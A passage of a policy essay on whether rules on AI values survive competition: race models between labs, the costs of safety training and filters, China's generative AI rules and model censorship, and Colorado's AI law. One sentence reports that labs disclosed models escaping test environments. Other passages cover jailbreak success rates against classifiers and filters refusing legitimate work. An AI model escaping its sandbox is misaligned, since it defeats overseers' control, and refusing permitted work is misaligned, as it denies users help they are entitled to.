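Governments also cannot count on a larger shared danger to slow a race. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a high enough risk of disaster makes restraint stable and racing unstable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which winning is worth so much that waiting loses its value, and the players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. The results differ mainly because arriving first has a different value in each model, and nobody knows its value for advanced AI.

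### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, attaches dates to a race of this kind. Gan imagines three AI labs passing through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

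A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so slower labs are better prepared when they reach each dangerous stage.

When the labs race, they each use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint gain, they use 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk. A rule that could delay them by at most a year would cut the risk only to 47 percent.

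The difference comes from how much safety each lab demands in return for another month's delay. Gan measures danger as a *cumulative hazard*, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by 0.25 percentage points, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future income. A racing lab counts only its own third of the danger, and it also worries about losing the prize. Its threshold is

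*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percentage points.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay adds 33 times as much safety as the common rule requires. With two labs instead of three, the threshold falls to 5 percent, the takeoff period lengthens to nearly 28 months and the risk drops to 53 percent.

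One lab can't achieve much alone. If it cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Milder restraint by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of what a common rule would. A lab that cuts its research to 10 percent lowers the risk to 68 percent, while a rule holding every lab to 10 percent would lower it to 52 percent.

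Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its findings about capability immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without needing the rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by going faster. Each lab's research would also bring all of them closer to danger, so each would consider the whole danger when deciding how fast to go. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The two results are consistent because teams in Armstrong's model learn how far ahead a rival is but can't use its discoveries, while labs in Gan's model share the discoveries themselves. Gan warns that real publication falls short of this ideal, since labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

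### The White House accord

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

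Part of the accord resembles a values rule, because companies are to make sure their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and its text leaves open whether governments should later make the measures law.

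The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits might still lead labs to spend more on safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by moving even more computing power from customers to capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to about 4 percent.

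These figures don't measure how long a country can keep a values rule. Gan models labs within one country, and a separate paper deals with restraint between countries. The rule these labs might adopt limits how fast they develop AI, not what the AI may value. The main inputs are also scenarios. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on research. If racing carries a 25 percent risk rather than 75 percent, a common rule removes only 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race.

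Gan's formulas also show that a values rule might disadvantage a lab much less than a rule on speed would. Suppose a values rule took a tenth of one lab's research computing power, perhaps for extra training and tests. The lab would finish about 0.6 months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to about 32.4 percent. A lab might well accept that for the sake of its home market, though it would never follow the common rule alone, which would cut its chance to 0.06 percent.

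### What value training costs current models

Researchers have measured the disadvantage of training today's models to behave as their makers intend. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines it as the usefulness a model loses on harmless requests, and compares each model with a version without safety training. Without that comparison, a researcher might mistake a model's weak grasp of a language for an effect of safety training. Most of the experiments teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so they are a reasonable guide to rules on AI values that forbid certain kinds of help, but a poorer guide to rules about flattery or political neutrality.

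*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large loss of accuracy from safety training. The researchers took a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the correct answers. The training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight processors. Training on short, fixed refusals cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 percent, but the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. Training on refusals with longer reasoning reduced accuracy less, to 56.3 percent, but left harmful answers at 30.8 percent.

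Much of this damage seems to have come from the training material. On one science test, another model lost only about one point of accuracy from the longer refusals, which Huang and colleagues suspected was because a related model had written them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this idea by rewriting safety examples to match how the model being trained normally writes. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent for the short refusals and by 21.2 percent for another set. The model lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from its normal writing.

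By November 2026 the loss of accuracy had almost disappeared in some experiments. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. Whenever a change that made a model safer would have made it worse at reasoning, their method removed the conflicting part. They tested three smaller models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and a much larger one on general knowledge only.

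| Model size (billions of parameters) | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| 671 (general knowledge only) | 86.6 | 85.3 |

Two of the models improved slightly and two got slightly worse, while the three smaller ones became much safer. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of safety tests, for example, rose from 44 to 93. But the refusal rate on harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones also rose, from 4.7 to 22.3 percent. It would have been 47.7 percent without extra training on harmless requests. Ordinary users ask such questions less often, so they would probably notice a smaller change.

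The experiment closest to a values rule comes from Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) retrained two open-weight models from the Chinese developer Qwen to follow a different written constitution. They first altered the models' internal parameters to weaken a pattern that distinguished value-laden answers from neutral ones. Then they trained the models on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer followed the constitution. On politically contested subjects, both models' agreement with the constitution rose by roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale. Their average score on 18 tests of general ability changed by no more than a point, and their refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points.

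Retraining raised the larger model's score for political neutrality from 51.5 to 85.3, but its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2 and its score under adversarial testing fell from 95.9 to 78.8. The smaller model lost less than two points on each of the robustness and adversarial tests. Retraining a model's political outlook may therefore weaken its other safeguards even when the model keeps its general ability.

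The final training run for the project's largest finished model cost less than $450,000 in computing, which covered much more than value training. Research, staff and earlier experiments brought the project's total to about $40 million. A government that dislikes the values in a rival's open-weight model could probably afford to replace them, but anyone else could then replace the government's values just as cheaply.

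Developers can also add values earlier, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text for this purpose had only a marginal effect on general abilities and required no new algorithms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The results so far support that advice and suggest that pointing cost, the cost of giving a system intended values at all, has fallen a good deal since early 2025.

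### What users lose to safeguards

Companies often supplement training with separate filters, which also need less computing power than they once did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that block requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The first version cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, but it needed 23.7 percent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. Its successor first runs a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious conversations to a more powerful filter. It needs about 1 percent more computing power, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

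Stricter filters can reduce a model's usefulness much more. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters diverted or refused many questions about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gathers results from independent tests. In one set of ten tests, Fable 5 came first even though a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to answer about 8 percent of the tasks. The testing company Vals AI found that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.1 to 74.9 percent. On a test of graduate-level science, though, its score fell from 93 to 56 percent, and its rank from second to 94th.

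If a jurisdiction had a similar rule, the average loss would therefore be a poor guide to who might leave. Most customers would barely notice the filters, but biologists would have a strong reason to use a foreign system. Better filters can recover some of this loss. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5 did at launch, though it still blocks some as a precaution. But in Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version and also refused more legitimate ones.

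Part of the loss comes from what the rule itself forbids, so it would remain even with perfect filters. A developer whose model refuses to help make weapons loses the customers who want that help. The published tests mostly measure whether models answer questions correctly, so they miss other losses of this kind, such as the sales an honest AI agent loses to one that lies.

### Whether the costs accumulate

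The studies measured losses of accuracy, harmless answers and computing power by comparing versions of a model at one time. None followed a developer through several generations to see whether it fell further behind. Suppose computing power were the only resource that mattered, and one of two equal blocs had to use a filter. The older filter, which needs 23.7 percent more computing power, would leave that bloc with about 45 percent of the effective total. The newer one, which needs 1 percent more, would leave it with 49.8 percent. A jurisdiction could bear either loss for a long time, provided it didn't keep the jurisdiction's companies from investing in the next model.

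Some restrictions would affect growth directly. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of a limit on how well Fable 5 helps people develop advanced language models. Anthropic introduced the limit, which includes help with designing AI chips and preparing the first stage of a model's training, because recent models can speed up their own development. A company that applies such a limit only to outsiders may slow its competitors more than itself. But if a country's law also stopped developers from using their own models for this work, each generation of AI would contribute less to the next.

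Gan assumes that labs' computing power doubles every six months. If a rule lengthened the doubling time to seven months in one bloc but not in an equally large rival, the gap in growth would be about 20 points a year. The regulated bloc's share of their combined computing power would fall from a half to a tenth in about eleven years. A ban on AI flattering teenagers would cost companies some revenue from teenagers, but would slow growth only to the extent that they would have reinvested it.

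## China's requirement that AI uphold core socialist values

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a values rule can survive competition. It has kept a binding rule since August 2023, while its developers compete with American ones for the technical lead. If the rule put them at a serious disadvantage, Chinese models should have fallen behind by now, or Beijing should have weakened the rule to prevent it. The comparison is rough, because the rule took effect just as China's AI industry was taking off, and there is no way to observe how the industry would have developed without it.

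### What the law requires

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4, as translated in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party lists twelve, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, which give an engineer very little to test. The article also bans more specific kinds of content, including content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or spreads false information.

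Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A provider that later discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model with further training and report the problem. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to fix a violation.

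The Measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore experiment freely, and a factory can use any model internally. Military systems are exempt for the same reason, so the rule doesn't apply where the Chinese government would worry most about a competitive disadvantage.

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a second set of rules, for services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on July 15, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Their stated purposes include the sound development of such services and national security, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation for companies investing in China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts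 rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the December 2025 draft did not cover in-house systems or products aimed at overseas users. New York signed a law on chatbots and children six months after the Chinese rules came out. Neither government had to compel the other, which gives some support to the idea that rules against widely disliked conduct can spread without a treaty.

### How a model passes

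A national standard, in force since November 2025, gives companies a way to measure whether a model upholds the values. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 kinds of risk, eight of which count as violations of the core socialist values, from subversion to pornography. It also describes three tests of a model's answers.

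| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number of questions asked | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A developer can't pass the test with a model that refuses everything, because the model has to answer questions about China's political system, history, culture and revolutionary martyrs. It must therefore be able to discuss politics in the approved way. The limit on unnecessary refusals also reduces how much usefulness the model loses to the content rules.

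The 90 percent pass mark lets one answer in ten contain something forbidden, but it applies to what the model produces before any filtering. Providers must also monitor what users type and cut off those who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. The standard suggests a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Developers must filter their training data too, and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy.

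In August 2024 a state standards institute and Fudan University published 2,100 practice questions for an earlier version of the tests. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) report in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* that a third of the questions concern core socialist values. One asks how a propagandist could hint at the Communist Party's corruption without directly criticising its leaders. The set leaves out some of the most sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown and the names of Mao Zedong and Xi Jinping, so companies have to prepare for those on their own.

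DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2025 standard, which may be one reason companies can meet it. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Officials do enforce registration. In 2024, 238 services completed it, and by November 2025 the total had reached 611, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The CAC also ran a campaign from April to July 2025 and reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

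### What competition changed

The CAC published a draft of the Measures on April 11, 2023, a little over four months after the release of ChatGPT. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which nobody can do for billions of pages of text from the internet. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve the data in these respects. It also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, and exempted research that never reaches the public. It kept the requirement to uphold core socialist values and most of the list of forbidden content.

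The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final text, including the state planning agency and the ministries for science and industry. They added a commitment to give development and security equal weight, which suggests that officials who wanted China to catch up with the United States had won concessions. But the draft's guarantee on training data was so impractical that even a government with no foreign rivals might have dropped it to have an AI industry at all.

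The technical standard has a similar history. In CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), regulators told providers to use more foreign-language training data, although foreign text is harder to keep politically safe. The 2024 version barred training on information that the government blocks, which ruled out Wikipedia. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat that ban in its section on training data, though developers still have to filter what they use. It is stricter in other ways, with more detail on copyright and personal information. The three pass marks were the same in 2024 and 2025. Beijing has been willing to bargain over how developers build a model, but much less willing to bargain over what the model may say.

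### What the models refuse to say

Chinese models answer political questions differently from foreign ones, which suggests that these rules have an effect. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, generally in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of them, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent, while the five other models refused 0 to 2.8 percent. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

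Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the gap. If Chinese models were weaker or more cautious, they should also have refused more of the less sensitive questions, but the gap on those was much smaller. If the cause were censored Chinese text in the training data, the models should have been far more open in English, but they were only somewhat more open. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, ChatGLM, was a version released before the Measures took effect. That would fit with the law having an effect, but it is one model, and it came from a university, which may have had different priorities from a company. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

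Besides refusing to answer, a model can leave sensitive material out of the answers it gives. DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning and the answer can be compared. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere. It returned an error or a blank reply for 12 of them. For another 72, the reasoning was on topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. Together, the two kinds of suppression affected 13 percent of the sensitive topics. This is probably an underestimate, because an answer can mention a topic and still omit important information about it.

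The most careful evidence that these models treat China as a special case comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in matching versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, and counted how often ten models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
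|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities. The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused over half of the requests to organise support for the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

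Liu and colleagues warn that comparing models by country of origin cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because Chinese and American developers also differ in their training data, designs and alignment methods. In their own broad comparison, the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but chance could easily have produced that result, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. Comparing how each model handles China and foreign countries is far more reliable because the comparison is made within a single model, but it shows only that the models single out China, which American models also do to a lesser degree. Chinese law is still the most likely main cause of the difference, because it makes registration a condition of release and the accompanying standard calls for models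 to refuse a set of political questions.

Developers seem to apply the rule more broadly than they need to. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests to criticise a government even when the requests involved no organising. When asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly identified whether they involved organising 95 percent of the time. A company that might lose its registration over one bad answer, and loses very little by refusing a harmless request, has good reason to be overcautious. Pan and Xu found a case in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

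Newer models may comply in a way that annoys users less. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can interpret images, including four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Between the first and last Qwen generations, outright refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent, while answers that promoted the government's account rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent. One answer described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade. The exact figures are uncertain, because AI judges did most of the labelling, human experts often disagreed about what counted as promotion, and the newer models were also larger. But if the trend is real, it makes the rule easier to sustain, because users who would look elsewhere after a refusal may not notice that a fluent answer leaves something out.

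### Why the rule has survived

The rule has met all three conditions for survival so far. It has been law for more than three years, officials enforce it, and it governs most of the AI that the Chinese public uses. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have become stronger competitors. As of December 2026, they make the best open-weight models in the world and trail the leading American systems by some months. The narrowing of the performance gap that Abiri cites also happened while the Measures were in force.

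That doesn't prove the rule hasn't held Chinese developers back. They might have caught up sooner without it, and American controls on chip exports have been slowing them down at the same time, which makes any effect of the rule harder to see. But the record does show that a country with the rule can keep up.

The simplest explanation for the rule's survival is that compliance is cheap. Most of what customers pay for, such as programming, translation and customer service, has nothing to do with Taiwan or the Communist Party. A company has to build question banks, filter data and maintain keyword lists, but the cost of this work doesn't rise in proportion to a model's abilities. The Thomson experiment on Qwen models suggests that developers can change a model's political outlook with almost no loss of general ability. The Chinese rule therefore seems to impose mainly a level cost. The 2023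 draft might have imposed a growth cost, because it would have restricted research and the supply of training data, but Beijing dropped those restrictions.

A closed home market has helped too. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Article 20 of the Measures provides for technical action against foreign services that break the rules. A Chinese user who dislikes a refusal can switch to another company, but that company has to follow the same rule. In terms of the payoff tables, China loses almost no business at home by keeping its rule. New York can fine a foreign chatbot company, but it has no national firewall to stop residents from using one that ignores the fine.

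The government also values this rule more than most governments value theirs, because the Party regards control of political speech as necessary to its own survival. Companies and investors know this. In October 2023, shares in the AI company iFlytek fell by nearly 10 percent after, according to Ito and Takaguchi, its model called Mao "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". Beijing might well keep the rule even if it became expensive. But it has never had to choose between dropping the rule and falling far behind the United States, so nobody knows how much growth it would sacrifice.

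Inside China, the three explanations are hard to tell apart because they all predict the same thing. Exports are more informative, because Chinese companies face open competition abroad and the Measures don't require them to restrict what foreign users see. If the restrictions lost these companies many customers, they would have a strong reason to remove them from the models they release worldwide. Yet the Chinese models tested by Liu and colleagues refused most requests about China even when asked in English. Some developers may keep the restrictions because they fear trouble at home. Even so, the rule's low cost is probably enough to explain why it has survived so far. The Party's priorities matter more for predicting what would happen if the cost rose.

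### The rule abroad

Chinese open-weight models have spread widely. Ito and Takaguchi counted 440 million downloads of Alibaba's models by August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, along with 5,125 versions fine-tuned by others. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one developer may download a model many times. Still, many products outside China are now built on models trained to satisfy Chinese regulators.

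Some of the training survives when a foreign company adapts a model. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of these, 17 Chinese models, and four versions of Llama, Meta's American open-weight model, on 300 of the Chinese practice questions on core socialist values. The Chinese models refused or hedged on an average of 41 percent of the questions, and the Llama models on 6 percent. Of the four Japanese models, two never refused or hedged, one did on 11 percent of the questions, and one did on 36 percent.

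The wording of the answers is better evidence of Chinese influence than a high refusal rate, because one of the Llama models avoided 21 percent of the questions. One Japanese model replied that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution. Another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. All four had undergone further training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why this had removed the political content from only two of them. They asked their questions in Chinese. Yang and colleagues found that questions in Chinese drew answers favouring the government's account almost three times as often as questions in English, so someone writing in Japanese might get fewer such answers.

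How far the rule's effects spread depends on where a developer puts the restrictions. A filter on DeepSeek's own servers does not affect copies of the model run elsewhere, but every copy keeps what the model learned in training. Yang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and the Chinese ones favoured the government's account in 13 percent of answers, compared with 4 percent for the others.

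Anyone who objects to the model's values can retrain it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. The Thomson experiment also suggests that a foreign company or government with a serious interest in removing China's values can do so at a modest cost.

Most users have little interest in removing the restrictions. A developer that gives its model away loses no sales when a foreigner dislikes its answer about Taiwan, so it has little reason to prepare a second version. A bank that uses the model to write software won't pay to correct answers its staff will never ask for. The restrictions therefore remain abroad as a default until someone cares enough to remove them. This is much weaker than the Brussels effect. No foreign court enforces China's rule, and Beijing can't make a Japanese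 company keep Qwen's political restrictions, although it has proposed a world AI body.

Chinese political views also reach foreign models that the rule doesn't cover. Waight (2026) found that institutions can influence AI systems they don't regulate by shaping the systems' training data, and used China's state-coordinated media as the main example. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). That influence comes from decades of control over the press and the internet, and it would continue even if China repealed the Measures.

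If a government mainly wants to control what its own public hears, it does little harm when foreigners retrain its models, and any influence its rules have on what models say abroad is an added benefit. Open weights would be a much bigger problem for a country that wanted to protect people everywhere. If it required its developers to train models never to manipulate children, a company abroad could download one and remove that restraint, much as Perplexity removed DeepSeek's.

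## Civilian AI rules in the United States and Europe

If competition easily destroys rules on AI values, it should have done so in the United States and Europe. Chinese companies can't escape their country's values rule by moving to another province, and the government blocks most foreign chatbots. American states lack these protections. A company that dislikes Colorado's law can move to Texas, Coloradans can use any chatbot they like, and the federal government can join a lawsuit against the state. The European Union has a far larger market than any state but few leading AI developers of its own.

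### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a college place. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by requiring developers and users of these systems to reduce the risks, notify the people affected and let them opt out. The state could have fined a company up to $20,000 per violation.

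Suppose a bank's system learns that people in certain postcodes default more often, and so turns down more black applicants than white applicants with the same income. The law would have obliged the bank and the developer to look for such effects and try to prevent them, even though nobody intended them. That duty was a values rule, because it limited what a system may favour. If the bank had to ignore postcodes and its predictions of default became slightly less accurate, the lost accuracy would be a content cost. The requirements to notify people and document systems were disclosure rules.

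Governor Jared Polis signed the law but wrote to legislators about his reservations. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes his concern for "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements across our state" and his dislike of a patchwork of state rules. A month later Polis, the attorney general Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Local businesses had told them that the expense of compliance might lead to job losses and make it harder to raise capital.

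An attempt to revise the law failed in the spring of 2025. In August, Polis recalled the legislature to close a $750 million budget gap and asked it to address the AI law too. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), a tentative deal between consumer advocates and part of the industry collapsed within a day, mainly over who would be liable when an AI system discriminated. Rodriguez told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Instead of revising the law, legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

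*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) attributes the delay to intensive lobbying. The state also had to consider its own costs of implementing the law, which its budget director expected to be between $2.5 million and $5 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law. According to the law firm Proskauer, xAI argued that designing and training AI models is expression protected by the First Amendment. Two weeks later, the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, yet exempted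 algorithms designed to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's request to block it.

The legislature then replaced the 2024 law before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

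### What replaced it

Colorado's new law starts on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A company must instead tell people when it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then correct wrong information and ask a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

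Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its effects on people, and DLA Piper considers the new provisions broader than comparable rules in other states. The law still gives consumers new rights, but it no longer has a rule on AI values, because a bank can now comply by explaining its refusals, regardless of which applicants its system favours.

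The bank still has to obey older laws against discrimination, which apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The new act sets out how courts should divide the blame between a system's developer and its user. Colorado therefore kept the principle that lenders may not discriminate but dropped the AI-specific duty to look for discrimination in advance. This protects applicants less, because someone denied a loan by a biased model rarely knows how it treated everyone else.

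The replacement could also weaken in practice before it has been tested. Weiser's office published draft regulations in October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that such a promise doesn't bind the attorney general and asks for at least twelve months before any duties apply. The draft regulations also cover a separate chatbot safety law that Colorado passed in 2026, so legislators were still willing to regulate AI.

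### Whether companies left

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* (2026) counts 98 companies that have left the state or passed it over since 2019, 27 of them in 2025. It links the decisions for which job figures were available to the loss of more than 13,600 jobs.

That is about 1,900 jobs a year in a state with roughly 3 million, or less than 0.1 percent. The count is incomplete because companies don't always announce that they are leaving, but it also includes many decisions that had nothing to do with AI. The Colorado Sun (2026) found that one company in the count, a cheesemaker, had closed an old plant in California and opened another in Texas, and that a solar manufacturer had abandoned its plans for Colorado after a major customer went bankrupt. State officials replied that 160 companies had chosen Colorado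 since 2019 with help from a tax credit and expected to create nearly 43,000 jobs.

The companies' destinations also count against the idea that they were fleeing AI regulation. Texas attracted the most companies (21), but California came second with 10. California has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

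The most prominent departure was Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments and was Colorado's most valuable public company. In February 2026 it announced that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. Rocky Mountain Voice, a partisan outlet, blamed the AI law and quoted a sentence about it from Palantir's annual filing, but that sentence only describes the law and its resemblance to Europe's. The Miami Herald's *Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Here are 5 takeaways* reports that the same filing listed activist protests as a risk. A union organiser who had helped lead protests told CBS News that no single thing had driven the company away.

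Colorado's law, like New York's chatbot law, covered companies based elsewhere if they did business in the state, so Palantir couldn't have escaped it just by moving its headquarters. The law gave companies a stronger reason to avoid customers in Colorado than to avoid having offices there, although executives may also have seen it as a sign of what the legislature would do next.

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so nobody can measure how many companies it would have driven out. *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion article in The Colorado Sun, cites an estimate that the law put $5.5 billion of output and 30,000 jobs at risk, each about 1 percent of the state's total. The estimate is a forecast, and business groups had an interest in a high figure.

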